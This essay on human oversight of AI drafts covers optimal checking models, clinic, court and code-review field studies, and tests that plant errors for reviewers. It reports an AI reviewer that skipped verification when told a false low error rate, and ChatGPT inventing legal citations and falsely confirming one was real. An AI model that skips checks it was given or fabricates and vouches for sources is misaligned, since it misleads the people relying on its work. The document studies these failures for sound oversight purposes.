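The first term is the time spent checking. The second is the repair cost, which applies to every error, and the third is the extra cost of errors the reviewer misses. Longer checking reduces only the third term, and by less and less as the checking continues.

| Minutes already spent checking | Later minutes saved per extra minute of checking |
|---|---|
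| 0 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 12.3 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.6 |

The reviewer should stop when an extra minute of checking saves only one minute later. That saving is *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* × exp(−*V*/*k*), and setting it equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

*V* = *k* × ln(*q*/threshold), where the threshold is *k*/(*c* − *R*)

In the example, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%, and the best checking time is about 12 minutes, in which a reviewer finds 92% of the errors. If fewer than 0.85% of the drafts were wrong, even the first minute of checking would not be worth it, and she should approve them all unread. This would be displaced review, because nobody could learn anything about a draft from her approval, but it would also be the right decision.

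Koopman's work already contained such a threshold. Koopman (1957) studied how to divide a limited amount of searching among several places, and Engler shows that a place should not be searched if the target is too unlikely to be there. Iida (1984) later assigned a cost to each unit of search time and a reward to finding the target, which is closer to a reviewer's position.

### A better model saves time but lets through as many errors

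Suppose the clinic gets a better language model. If the reviewer knows the new error rate and adjusts her checking to it, the formula gives the following results.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Escaped errors, as a share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
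| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the model becomes 30 times more accurate, yet the same number of errors reach patients. The whole improvement goes to saving the reviewer time, because her decision to stop depends only on the chance that an undetected error remains. Another minute of checking stops being worthwhile once that chance falls to 0.85%, which happens sooner if it starts at 1% than at 30%.

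A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a reviewer has become complacent. In this example, a reviewer whose catch rate fell from 92% to 15% would have done exactly what she should. But real searchers may not adjust this much. The radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare, but the increase was far smaller than the 50-fold rise the formula predicts.

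Fewer errors escape when they are easier to find. If links to the patient's record cut *k* from 5 minutes to 2, the threshold would fall to 0.34%. With 10% of drafts wrong, the reviewer would check for about 7 minutes instead of 12 and let through fewer than half as many errors. Higher stakes also reduce escaped errors, because they make longer checking worthwhile.

### The cost of believing that errors are rare

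Suppose 10% of the drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 1% are. She uses the same formula with her mistaken estimate and checks for 50 seconds.

| Expected minutes per draft | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Repairing the errors she finds | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 18.3 | 51.8 |

She now lets through 8.5% of drafts with an error in them, ten times as many as before. Anyone timing her would conclude that she had become 12 minutes faster per draft, but once the later costs are included, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more. If a reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor *m* and still does some checking, the loss is

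*k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

Checking too much wastes far less time than checking too little, which can lose somebody ten hours. A reviewer convinced that every draft contained an error would check for 24 minutes, and her total would be only 7 minutes above the best possible.

### How far the model can be trusted

Some of Lijo's assumptions matter less than they seem to. Lijo allows at most one error per draft, but if errors occur independently and are equally hard to find, the same formula works with the average number of errors substituted for *q*. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. If she instead stops at the first error, slightly more errors escape when the model is better. They escape in 0.84% of drafts when 2% of drafts are wrong, and in 0.60% when 30% are wrong. In practice, finding one error may be a reason to keep looking, since a draft with one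 mistake may well have others.

The exponential curve is more doubtful. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) called it fairly realistic for many military searches but said it had definite drawbacks elsewhere. Someone who reads a letter from top to bottom isn't searching at random, and eventually reaches the end. When Lijo tried two other curves, the formula for the best checking time no longer held and the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. The conclusion about misplaced trust is more secure, because Lijo proves that, whatever the shape of the curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer or lets fewer errors through than one who knows it.

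A bigger problem is that, in the formula, the reviewer can find any error if she looks long enough. Most of the people tested by Beck and colleagues accepted a figure that broke a definition, and another ten minutes might not have helped them if they didn't understand the definition. If half the errors in the example are ones the reviewer can't recognise, her best checking time falls to 9 minutes, because there is less to find, and 5.9% of drafts go out with an error. A better model would now improve the finished work, because it would make fewer of the errors she can't catch.

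The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that every repair is correct. A doctor who replaces a correct dose with a wrong one has spent time making the letter worse, so the best amount of checking is lower than the formula suggests for a reviewer who often makes this mistake.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate. Suppose a team wants to stop checking because it thinks that fewer than 0.85% of its drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident of that, it would have to audit about 352 drafts and find no errors (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the threshold). The result would apply only to that kind of draft, so 352 clean appointment letters would not justify approving medication advice without reading it.

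### When somebody else pays for the error

So far the doctor has counted the ten hours as her own loss, but most of that loss may fall on a patient, a colleague or an insurer. Suppose that an escaped error takes only 60 minutes of her own time, in apologies and paperwork, and 540 minutes of other people's. Her own threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. Since 10% of the drafts are wrong, checking no longer saves her time, and she approves everything unread.

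The total time spent per draft rises from 18 minutes to 60, but her share is only 6 minutes, compared with about 14 if she checked for 12 minutes. Telling her the true error rate wouldn't change how she reviews, because she already knows it. So when reviewers approve drafts within seconds, their team has to find out whether they think errors are rare or just aren't affected by them.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. A worker chooses whether to do a task herself or hand it to an AI, and then how carefully to verify the AI's output. She weighs her own rewards against her own effort. The institution cares more than she does about whether the result is right, and less about how much effort she spends.

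In this model, unlike in Lijo's, a better AI can make the finished work worse. In one numerical setting, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, which also subtracts 30% of her effort from its own payoff. Suppose she can't spot the AI's errors and needs 1.2 units of effort to do the task. Handing it to the AI would save her that effort but lower the success rate by ten percentage points, a loss to her of 1.4 units, so she does it herself.

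Now suppose the AI's success rate rises to 70%. She loses only 0.7 units by handing over the task and saves 1.2, so she delegates it and checks nothing. The overall success rate drops from 75% to 70%, and the institution loses 1.3 units to save 0.36. This happens even though nobody is lazy, biased or mistaken about how good the AI is. If she also overestimated the AI, she would hand over her work sooner. Lijo's model leaves out this effect because its reviewer always starts from an AI draft and can't choose to write the letter herself.

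A shortage of time can have a similar result. In Huang and colleagues' model, when time is limited, some workers who would have done the task themselves no longer have time to, so they hand it over without verification. The model also predicts that paying people to verify would help, provided the institution can observe them doing it. That condition is hard to meet because people can appear to be checking when they aren't, as Bainbridge's operators did when they filled in logs without noticing the numbers.

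Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data, but they don't claim to have tested any of this. Their example is one radiologist, who took about a third less time per case with AI and got 15 of 38 cases entirely right, compared with 17 without it. The difference of two cases could easily be chance.

### AI reviewers that were told the error rate

*Counting the Bandages* includes an experiment in which the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a person. It checked short briefs, each with nine figures taken from three companies' financial reports. Another model had drafted the briefs, and Lijo had put a wrong figure into some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a report at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs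 were wrong.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose. The increase was not gradual, as the formula predicts it should be, because in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it usually checked nothing. At 5%, it checked every line in about half of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did. At 2% and 5%, a single lookup would have been slightly better than either extreme, since it was enough to catch about a third of the errors.

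Lijo then set the drafter's error rate at 30% but told the AI reviewer it was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

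The reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the errors that escaped were ones it hadn't checked. People, by contrast, can look straight at an error without recognising it. The reviewer was a single model whose instructions stated the costs, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a doctor who wasn't given those costs would behave. The experiment also couldn't test whether escaped errors stay constant as drafts improve, because nine lookups were enough to check everything.

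### Do people weigh the cost of checking?

People seem to check more when checking is easier or pays better. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 people in five studies to find the way out of mazes. An AI suggested one of four exits for each maze. The researchers made its suggestion wrong on about a fifth of the mazes and measured how often people accepted the wrong suggestions.

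When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. For some participants, the researchers also highlighted the AI's route. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the line. In the hardest mazes, the highlighting led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. It made no clear difference in easy mazes, which took little effort to solve. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following the words was nearly as tedious as solving the maze.

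One group of 15 people saw the route turn blue after it had crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. People would also give up some of their pay for an easier check, sacrificing about two cents more per maze for a highlighted route than for a written one.

These results fit the idea that people check more when *k* is small, but effort may not be the whole explanation. Some people may have tried to solve a hard maze, got lost, and accepted the AI's exit because they had no better answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues also kept the AI's accuracy the same, so we can't tell whether people would have checked less if the AI had been right more often. Explanations outside the experiment also rarely expose an error as plainly as a line drawn through a maze wall.

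In the fourth study, 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered for checking emissions figures had no such effect, perhaps because tracing a route through a maze takes only patience, while checking the figures also requires knowing which emissions belong in the total.

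## What happens to review in clinics, courts, offices and software teams?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which outputs were wrong because they had inserted the errors themselves. At work, usually nobody knows which outputs are wrong. A hospital's computer can record whether a doctor started from the AI's draft, and a software project records who approved each change, but neither record includes the errors that everyone overlooked. Field studies can therefore show how people treat AI drafts at work, but only occasionally how many errors they miss.

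### Doctors who preferred a blank page

In the spring of 2024, clinicians at a large Dutch hospital could start a reply to a patient's message from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 of these clinicians. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but more than half of those replies overlapped with the draft by less than 10% on a standard measure of shared wording. Clinicians clearly kept part of the draft in 227 replies, about a quarter of the total.

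The 10% cut-off is rough. Replies below it had a median score of 58% on a second measure of overlap, compared with 16% for replies written from a blank page, so some of these doctors probably kept more of the draft than the first measure suggests.

In one exchange, a patient who had recently had norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft recommended waiting three weeks after the symptoms. The doctor advised four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. She had clearly considered the advice as well as the wording, but we can't tell whether three weeks would have been a mistake.

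The drafts saved hardly any time. The median reply took 153 seconds when doctors kept part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page. Doctors who used the draft spent less time writing (74 seconds, compared with 88) but more time reading before they began (53 seconds, compared with 34). They produced longer replies in about the same time (54 words, compared with 34).

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues conclude that their results imply safe use. But they didn't count errors in the drafts or the replies, so the results don't show whether the doctors' changes made the replies safer.

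Staff at a large health system in New York used drafts even less. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals used the drafts 19.4% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024, according to audit logs. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff saw many drafts that served no purpose. The logs track how often staff used the drafts but don't track errors.

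The two hospitals seem fairly typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used.

Doctors in experiments have accepted drafts much more readily than those in the clinic pilots. The Indian eye doctors submitted most drafts unchanged, and many of the doctors in Biro's experiment sent even the faulty ones unedited. Doctors in a live clinic can ignore a draft, and they may know the patient. The pilots also used models from 2023 and 2024, whose drafts may have needed more work than those of current models. The lower acceptance in the pilots doesn't show whether their doctors would have caught more of the errors in Biro's drafts, since a doctor can discard a draft because she dislikes its tone.

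### Notes about a conversation the doctor remembers

A doctor who reviews an AI-written visit note has an advantage over one who reviews an AI-written reply to a message, because she took part in the conversation the note describes. At UC Davis Health in California, 31 doctors volunteered to try software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It drafted 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026) asked the doctors to rate a sample of the drafts for errors, and the doctors rated 356.

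| What the doctors reported | Share of the 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| The draft left out something they would have included | 18.0% |
| The draft contained something nobody had said | 11.5% |
| The draft misattributed or wrongly included something from the visit | 9.3% |
| At least one error could have caused serious harm | 5.3% |

One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a serious error.

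The true number could well be higher. The doctors who rated the drafts also had to review them, so the count leaves out any error they failed to notice. They usually rated the drafts within a day, with a median delay of about four hours, and relied on their memory of the visit. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies compare the notes with transcripts. They didn't report how many of the serious errors remained in the final notes.

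Omissions were the most common complaint, so doctors can notice missing material when they know what happened and someone asks them about it, but the complaints don't show how many omissions they overlooked.

The software company supplied editing figures for 960 of the notes. Doctors left 14.9% of these unchanged, and in half of them they changed no more than 9% of the words. In a different set of notes, which doctors rated, they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts. The comparison is loose because the sets differ, but doctors seem to have edited many drafts that had no errors. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a note properly, according to *For the record*.

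### Dictated notes, where review worked

There is one large study of real medical notes in which researchers knew roughly how many errors there were, though it predates language models. In 2016, doctors at two American health organisations dictated their notes, speech recognition software turned the recordings into text, professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and the doctors then reviewed and signed it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared each version of 217 of these notes with a transcript the researchers made themselves by replaying the recording at different speeds.

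| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

*For the record* cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference to notes. It does, but most of the difference came from the transcriptionists. They cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then removed about half of what was left. (These are net figures, because a reviewer can also introduce new errors.)

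The transcriptionists had several advantages over a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted letter. Correcting text was their main job, whereas it interrupts the doctor's, and transcriptionists normally work with the recording at hand. Many of the errors were also absurd, which made them easier to spot. The software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", and "serial" into "cereal", the kind of mistake a language model rarely makes. Such errors are close to what Bainbridge recommended when she advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

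One error that survived both reviews was much less obvious. A doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The sentence still made sense, but it now meant the patient should take the drug every four hours regardless of pain.

Still, omissions were not much harder to catch than additions overall. The transcriptionists reduced the number of dropped words or phrases by 94% and the number of added ones by about 95%, which supports the idea that reviewers can find omissions when they can check against the source.

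Even this count of errors is approximate. Two people independently searched the notes for errors, and in a subset of 33 notes each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the missed errors were minor changes to ordinary words. But both people had a correct transcript and no other task, so a busy reviewer is unlikely to find every error.

### Invented citations in court

The best-known failures of review involve court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers in 2023 over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. One of the lawyers had tried to check one of the made-up cases by asking ChatGPT itself whether the case was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

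Lawyers keep making this mistake. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about invented material, which held several hundred cases by the end of 2025. Wright (2026), in *The silent threat of AI complacency*, mentions an Australian lawyer who faced sanctions in late 2025 over false citations from an AI and admitted that he hadn't verified them.

An invented case is one of the easiest errors to catch because a lawyer can look it up in a legal database, so these failures mostly show that nobody checked. The experts who overlooked invented references in AI answers to scholarly questions made a similar mistake.

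The growing list of court cases can't show how often lawyers miss invented citations in AI drafts, because nobody records how many they remove before filing. Suppose courts have found 1,000 filings with invented citations. Lawyers missed 1% of the faulty drafts if they had corrected another 99,000 before filing, but half if they had corrected only 1,000. The list also includes people who represented themselves and leaves out any invented citation that no judge or opponent noticed.

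The list is also skewed towards errors that are easy to prove, such as citing a case that doesn't exist. A draft that misreads a real case, or leaves out the precedent that decides the matter, could do the client more harm but may never lead to a sanction.

When a lawyer doesn't check AI-generated work, the opposing lawyers and the judge have to search for decisions that don't exist. *AI Debt*, a conceptual article that reviews evidence from legal practice and other fields, describes unvalidated AI work as a debt that somebody other than the borrower often has to repay. The lawyer has the same incentive as the doctor who approves letters unread, because other people bear most of the consequences, but courts can shift some of them back to the lawyer with a fine.

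### Code written by AI agents

Software teams keep better records of review than any other profession. A programmer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before somebody merges it into the program. AI agents now submit pull requests too.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Including those reviewed only by other AI programs, 84% had no recorded human review.

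However, many of these projects may review very little code, whether agents or people write it. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects.

| Review on record, same projects | Pull requests by AI agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing agents' and humans' code equally often, but 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Excluding these and other automated commands, there were about 43 human comments per 100 pull requests by agents and 74 per 100 by humans. The remaining comments include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so Duma and colleagues can't say how many contained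 any criticism. An empty record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code, because a programmer may read an agent's code on her own computer and merge it without comment.

A similar gap appears in projects that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and counts how often somebody other than the author formally reviewed a pull request. The rate stayed at about 80% for code without traces of AI and was typically eight percentage points lower for code with them. But the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a few prolific people. Among those who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

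Other measures of attention are mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, which could mean lighter review or just smaller changes. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments. The paper interprets this as closer engagement by reviewers, but the difference was small, and some of the extra comments may come from the agents. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), conversations about AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds because the agents kept replying. A longer conversation doesn't necessarily mean closer review, since it can result from a reviewer having to request the same correction several times.

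Developers were also approving code without comment long before AI agents existed. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites earlier research in which 64.7% of pull requests received no comments and 18% received little more than "looks good to me". Reporting such figures only for AI-written code would make the problem look new.

#### A company that doubled its output

The clearest evidence of change over time comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The company roughly reached that target after ten months, and by then about 90% of pull requests carried a label saying that AI had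 written them.

Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests. Much of the reviewing moved to automated tools, which soon covered more pull requests than people did. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The company had hoped to double productivity, and He and colleagues point out that its measure recorded the faster output but not the change in who was checking it.

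Yet the rates at which engineers undid or later fixed merged changes stayed flat. Perhaps people's earlier reviews had not been catching much, or the automated reviewers caught the same errors. The AI may also have written better code than people had, making up for weaker review, and some faults may not have come to light yet. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Even at a flat rate, doubling the number of changes would roughly double the number of faulty ones, as in the example of the clinic that sent four times as many letters.

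#### Faults found after merging

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for faults that reviewers had let through by searching for later changes that fixed something a merged pull request had introduced. They used an AI model to confirm each match, after testing the model against human judgements. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

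More errors therefore escaped in agents' code, but this doesn't show that people reviewed it less well. Agents may have submitted more errors, and reviewers may have caught the same share. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of task. Agents made about 70% of the fixes to their own code, so some projects may have fixed small faults that they would have left alone if a person had to fix them. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

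Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared pull requests on what reviewers could have seen at the time of merging. Those that later needed a fix mostly looked the same as those that didn't. Within a project, though, a pull request with ten times as many commits (separately saved steps of work) had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

Reviewers sometimes object to the wrong things. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged some agents' pull requests that had serious security flaws, including one type that lets an attacker run commands on the machine. They rejected others over inconsistent style or missing tests. Missing tests are a reasonable ground for rejection, but a project can seem strict because it rejects untidy code and still merge dangerous code.

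### Office workers who skip the check

Most office work leaves no record of review, so researchers have to ask people what they do. In a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 66% of those who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*). This figure includes everyone who has ever done so, whether once or every time. It doesn't measure how much AI output goes unchecked or whether any of that output was wrong.

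People Matters, a trade publication, describes a later study in which 69% of AI users admitted sharing AI-assisted work that they had not properly verified, did not fully understand or could not defend. Checking also appears to be common. In another survey the publication cites, of 8,744 managers and employees, 63% of employees said that having to review AI output had created extra work.

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, calls this effort the "verification burden". *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Feigh thinks checking is hard partly because it has no natural end. Someone writing a report usually knows when it is good enough, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. An office worker checking an AI-written market analysis can't calculate when to stop, as the reviewer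 in Lijo's model could, because the worker doesn't know the error rate or how quickly they find errors.

The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its software output, so the claim in Wilkins's headline that errors erase any productivity gains from AI is too sweeping, at least for software. But output per engineer doesn't include the time that colleagues or customers later lose to errors.

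#### Who has to answer for the check?

Some workers may skip the check because nobody will ask them about it. Le and Kunz (2026) tested this in six experiments with 1,370 people, reported in *When humans stop thinking*. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and decided whether to accept four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two were wrong, including one that said the shop was open around the clock, although the instructions gave its opening hours. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go to the client without a manager seeing them.

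People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency. Those with higher scores were more likely to accept wrong posts, but not clearly more likely to accept correct ones. They were therefore worse at telling wrong posts from correct ones, which is a move towards displaced review.

The pattern was similar among 160 retail workers who reviewed an AI summary of customer comments. The summary said customers liked the choice of colours, but no customer had mentioned colours. Years of experience made no clear difference. Workers who felt readier to use AI were more likely to accept the false summary, which fits Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics made better reviewers.

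In a later experiment, the AI's report on a refund left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Low accountability was most strongly linked to complacency when the task was complicated and participants read that they had several other urgent jobs. The link was weak or unclear when the task was simpler or the workload was lighter.

Le and Kunz assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses used how accountable people said they felt, a weakness that the summary of their results omits. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions. The participants were also imagining a job, and a wrong post had no consequences for them.

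Press coverage has also simplified the findings. Le and Kunz measured willingness to check, which complacency reduced more when the work depended on teammates. Wright writes that people in interdependent teams assumed someone else would catch the errors. Le and Kunz proposed this as an explanation, but it is harder to know whether those participants were counting on a colleague or just felt that the result wasn't theirs.

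A shortage of experienced reviewers could make the problem worse. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that experts who tire of checking AI output may resign, leaving review to junior colleagues who trust the output more and approve it quickly. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how often it happens.

### Where people rewrite drafts and where they let them through

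Reviewers seem most likely to discard a draft when they can easily do the work themselves. A Dutch doctor who ignored the draft lost about four seconds on a typical reply, if the two groups of messages were comparable. She had also read the patient's question and probably had an answer in mind. An engineer with twice as many pull requests as before can't rewrite every one, and may not know how she would have solved the problem. If she doesn't approve the code, she can realistically only send it back to the agent or leave it in the queue.

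It also matters who will see the work next and whether the reviewer will have to explain it. Lawyers still file invented citations, even though their opponents have every reason to look them up. The threat of exposure is evidently not enough for someone who doesn't realise that a citation can be invented, or who believes that asking the chatbot counts as checking.

Differences between professions may matter less than differences within them. In the Dutch hospital, neurologists started from the AI's draft 95% of the time and gastroenterologists 30%, although the model had the same instructions for both. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that the drafts suited some kinds of message better than others. In the Californian pilot, one doctor changed 1.9% of the words in an average note and another changed 69.3%. Some of that range must reflect personal taste. A team therefore can't infer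 how its own members review just from the fact that they work in a hospital or a software company.

Frequent rejection doesn't show that reviewers are finding errors either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Projects also reject changes because someone else has already solved the problem. The transcriptionists who corrected dictated notes changed thousands of words, and we know that most of those changes were improvements only because Zhou and colleagues checked the notes against the recordings.

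## How can a test with planted errors show whether reviewers are checking?

A team can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. It must also count how often they object to sound drafts.

The alternative to testing reviewers is usually paperwork. The EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether a company complies. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether somebody has warned the reviewers about trusting AI too much and whether there is a stop button. Or the auditor could test whether the reviewers detect wrong outputs. A company whose reviewers approve everything unread could pass the checklist. But testing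 costs more and takes expertise, and the results may not hold in another setting or after an update to the AI.

### Guns that exist only on the screen

Airports have tested their baggage screeners with planted threats for years. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. It then records whether the screener found the threat and gives them feedback. The planted images also make threats appear more often, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the planted threats must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

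In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images and estimated that 34% of the full set looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay in plain view, where no terrorist would put them. This was a problem in 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags.

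The raters knew that every image contained a projected threat, so they might have missed some of these flaws on the job. Still, Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the airport's figure probably overstates how well screeners would find real weapons. The figure remains useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more projected threats also do better on a certification test.

A clinic can't copy this system unchanged. The airport's score leaves out false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would get 100%. Planted errors are also riskier in a clinic. The airport's gun is only a projected image, but a wrong dose planted in a letter will reach the patient unless somebody removes it.

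### Building the test

The planted errors should resemble the ones the AI makes. A team can start from mistakes that staff or customers have reported, then add kinds that people seldom notice. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial test that their institute is developing to measure how well people work with AI. They plant two kinds of error common in machine-written summaries: statements that the source doesn't support, and omissions. A separate program inserts the errors after the AI has written its draft. When the researchers asked the AI itself to state a falsehood, it refused, and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why.

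Reviewers must be able to catch each planted error with the knowledge and documents their job gives them. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 planted errors for this kind of reason. But a team shouldn't discard an error just because it is hard to catch. If doctors are supposed to know the right dose of a medicine, a wrong dose in a letter is a fair test even when nothing else in the letter contradicts it.

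Someone also has to check that the drafts without planted errors are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who finds a real mistake in one will be marked as raising a false alarm. Some of these drafts should include true but surprising statements, as Peh and colleagues recommend, so that reviewers can't score well by objecting to whatever looks odd. Ideally, the team makes two versions of each draft, one with the error and one without, and randomly assigns them to different reviewers. Any difference in how often reviewers object is then due to the error rather than the draft's length or subject.

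Reviewers should know that the team runs tests, but not when or on which drafts. They might behave slightly more naturally if they didn't know about the tests at all, but they would have good reason to resent the secrecy if they found out later. The test drafts should arrive in the same queue and format as the others.

The safest test uses closed cases and a queue that can't send anything. If the team plants errors in live work, the system has to hold every test draft after the review, whatever the reviewer decided, and restore the original. Someone should then review the original from scratch, because the first reviewer was editing the altered version. A live test should exclude urgent messages, since holding them delays the reply. Before the test ends, the team should account for every planted error, including any copies in patients' records or in data for training the next model.

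A reviewer has caught an error only if they flagged or corrected that error. In Biro's experiment, some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in. Likewise, an edit to a correct sentence is a false alarm only if it changes the meaning, so merely shortening the sentence doesn't count.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this rule to five AI models that reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which were wrong. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, and 98% of those rejections named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a long account of the checks the recommending AI had supposedly done. A test that contained only errors would have rated this model nearly perfect.

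### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how people find errors in AI output. The theory assumes that each draft makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound drafts look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer objects whenever the suspicion passes a certain level.

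Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong drafts arouse and the average that sound drafts arouse. The criterion, *c*, is the level at which the reviewer objects. If *H* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *F* is the share of sound drafts they flag, then

d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

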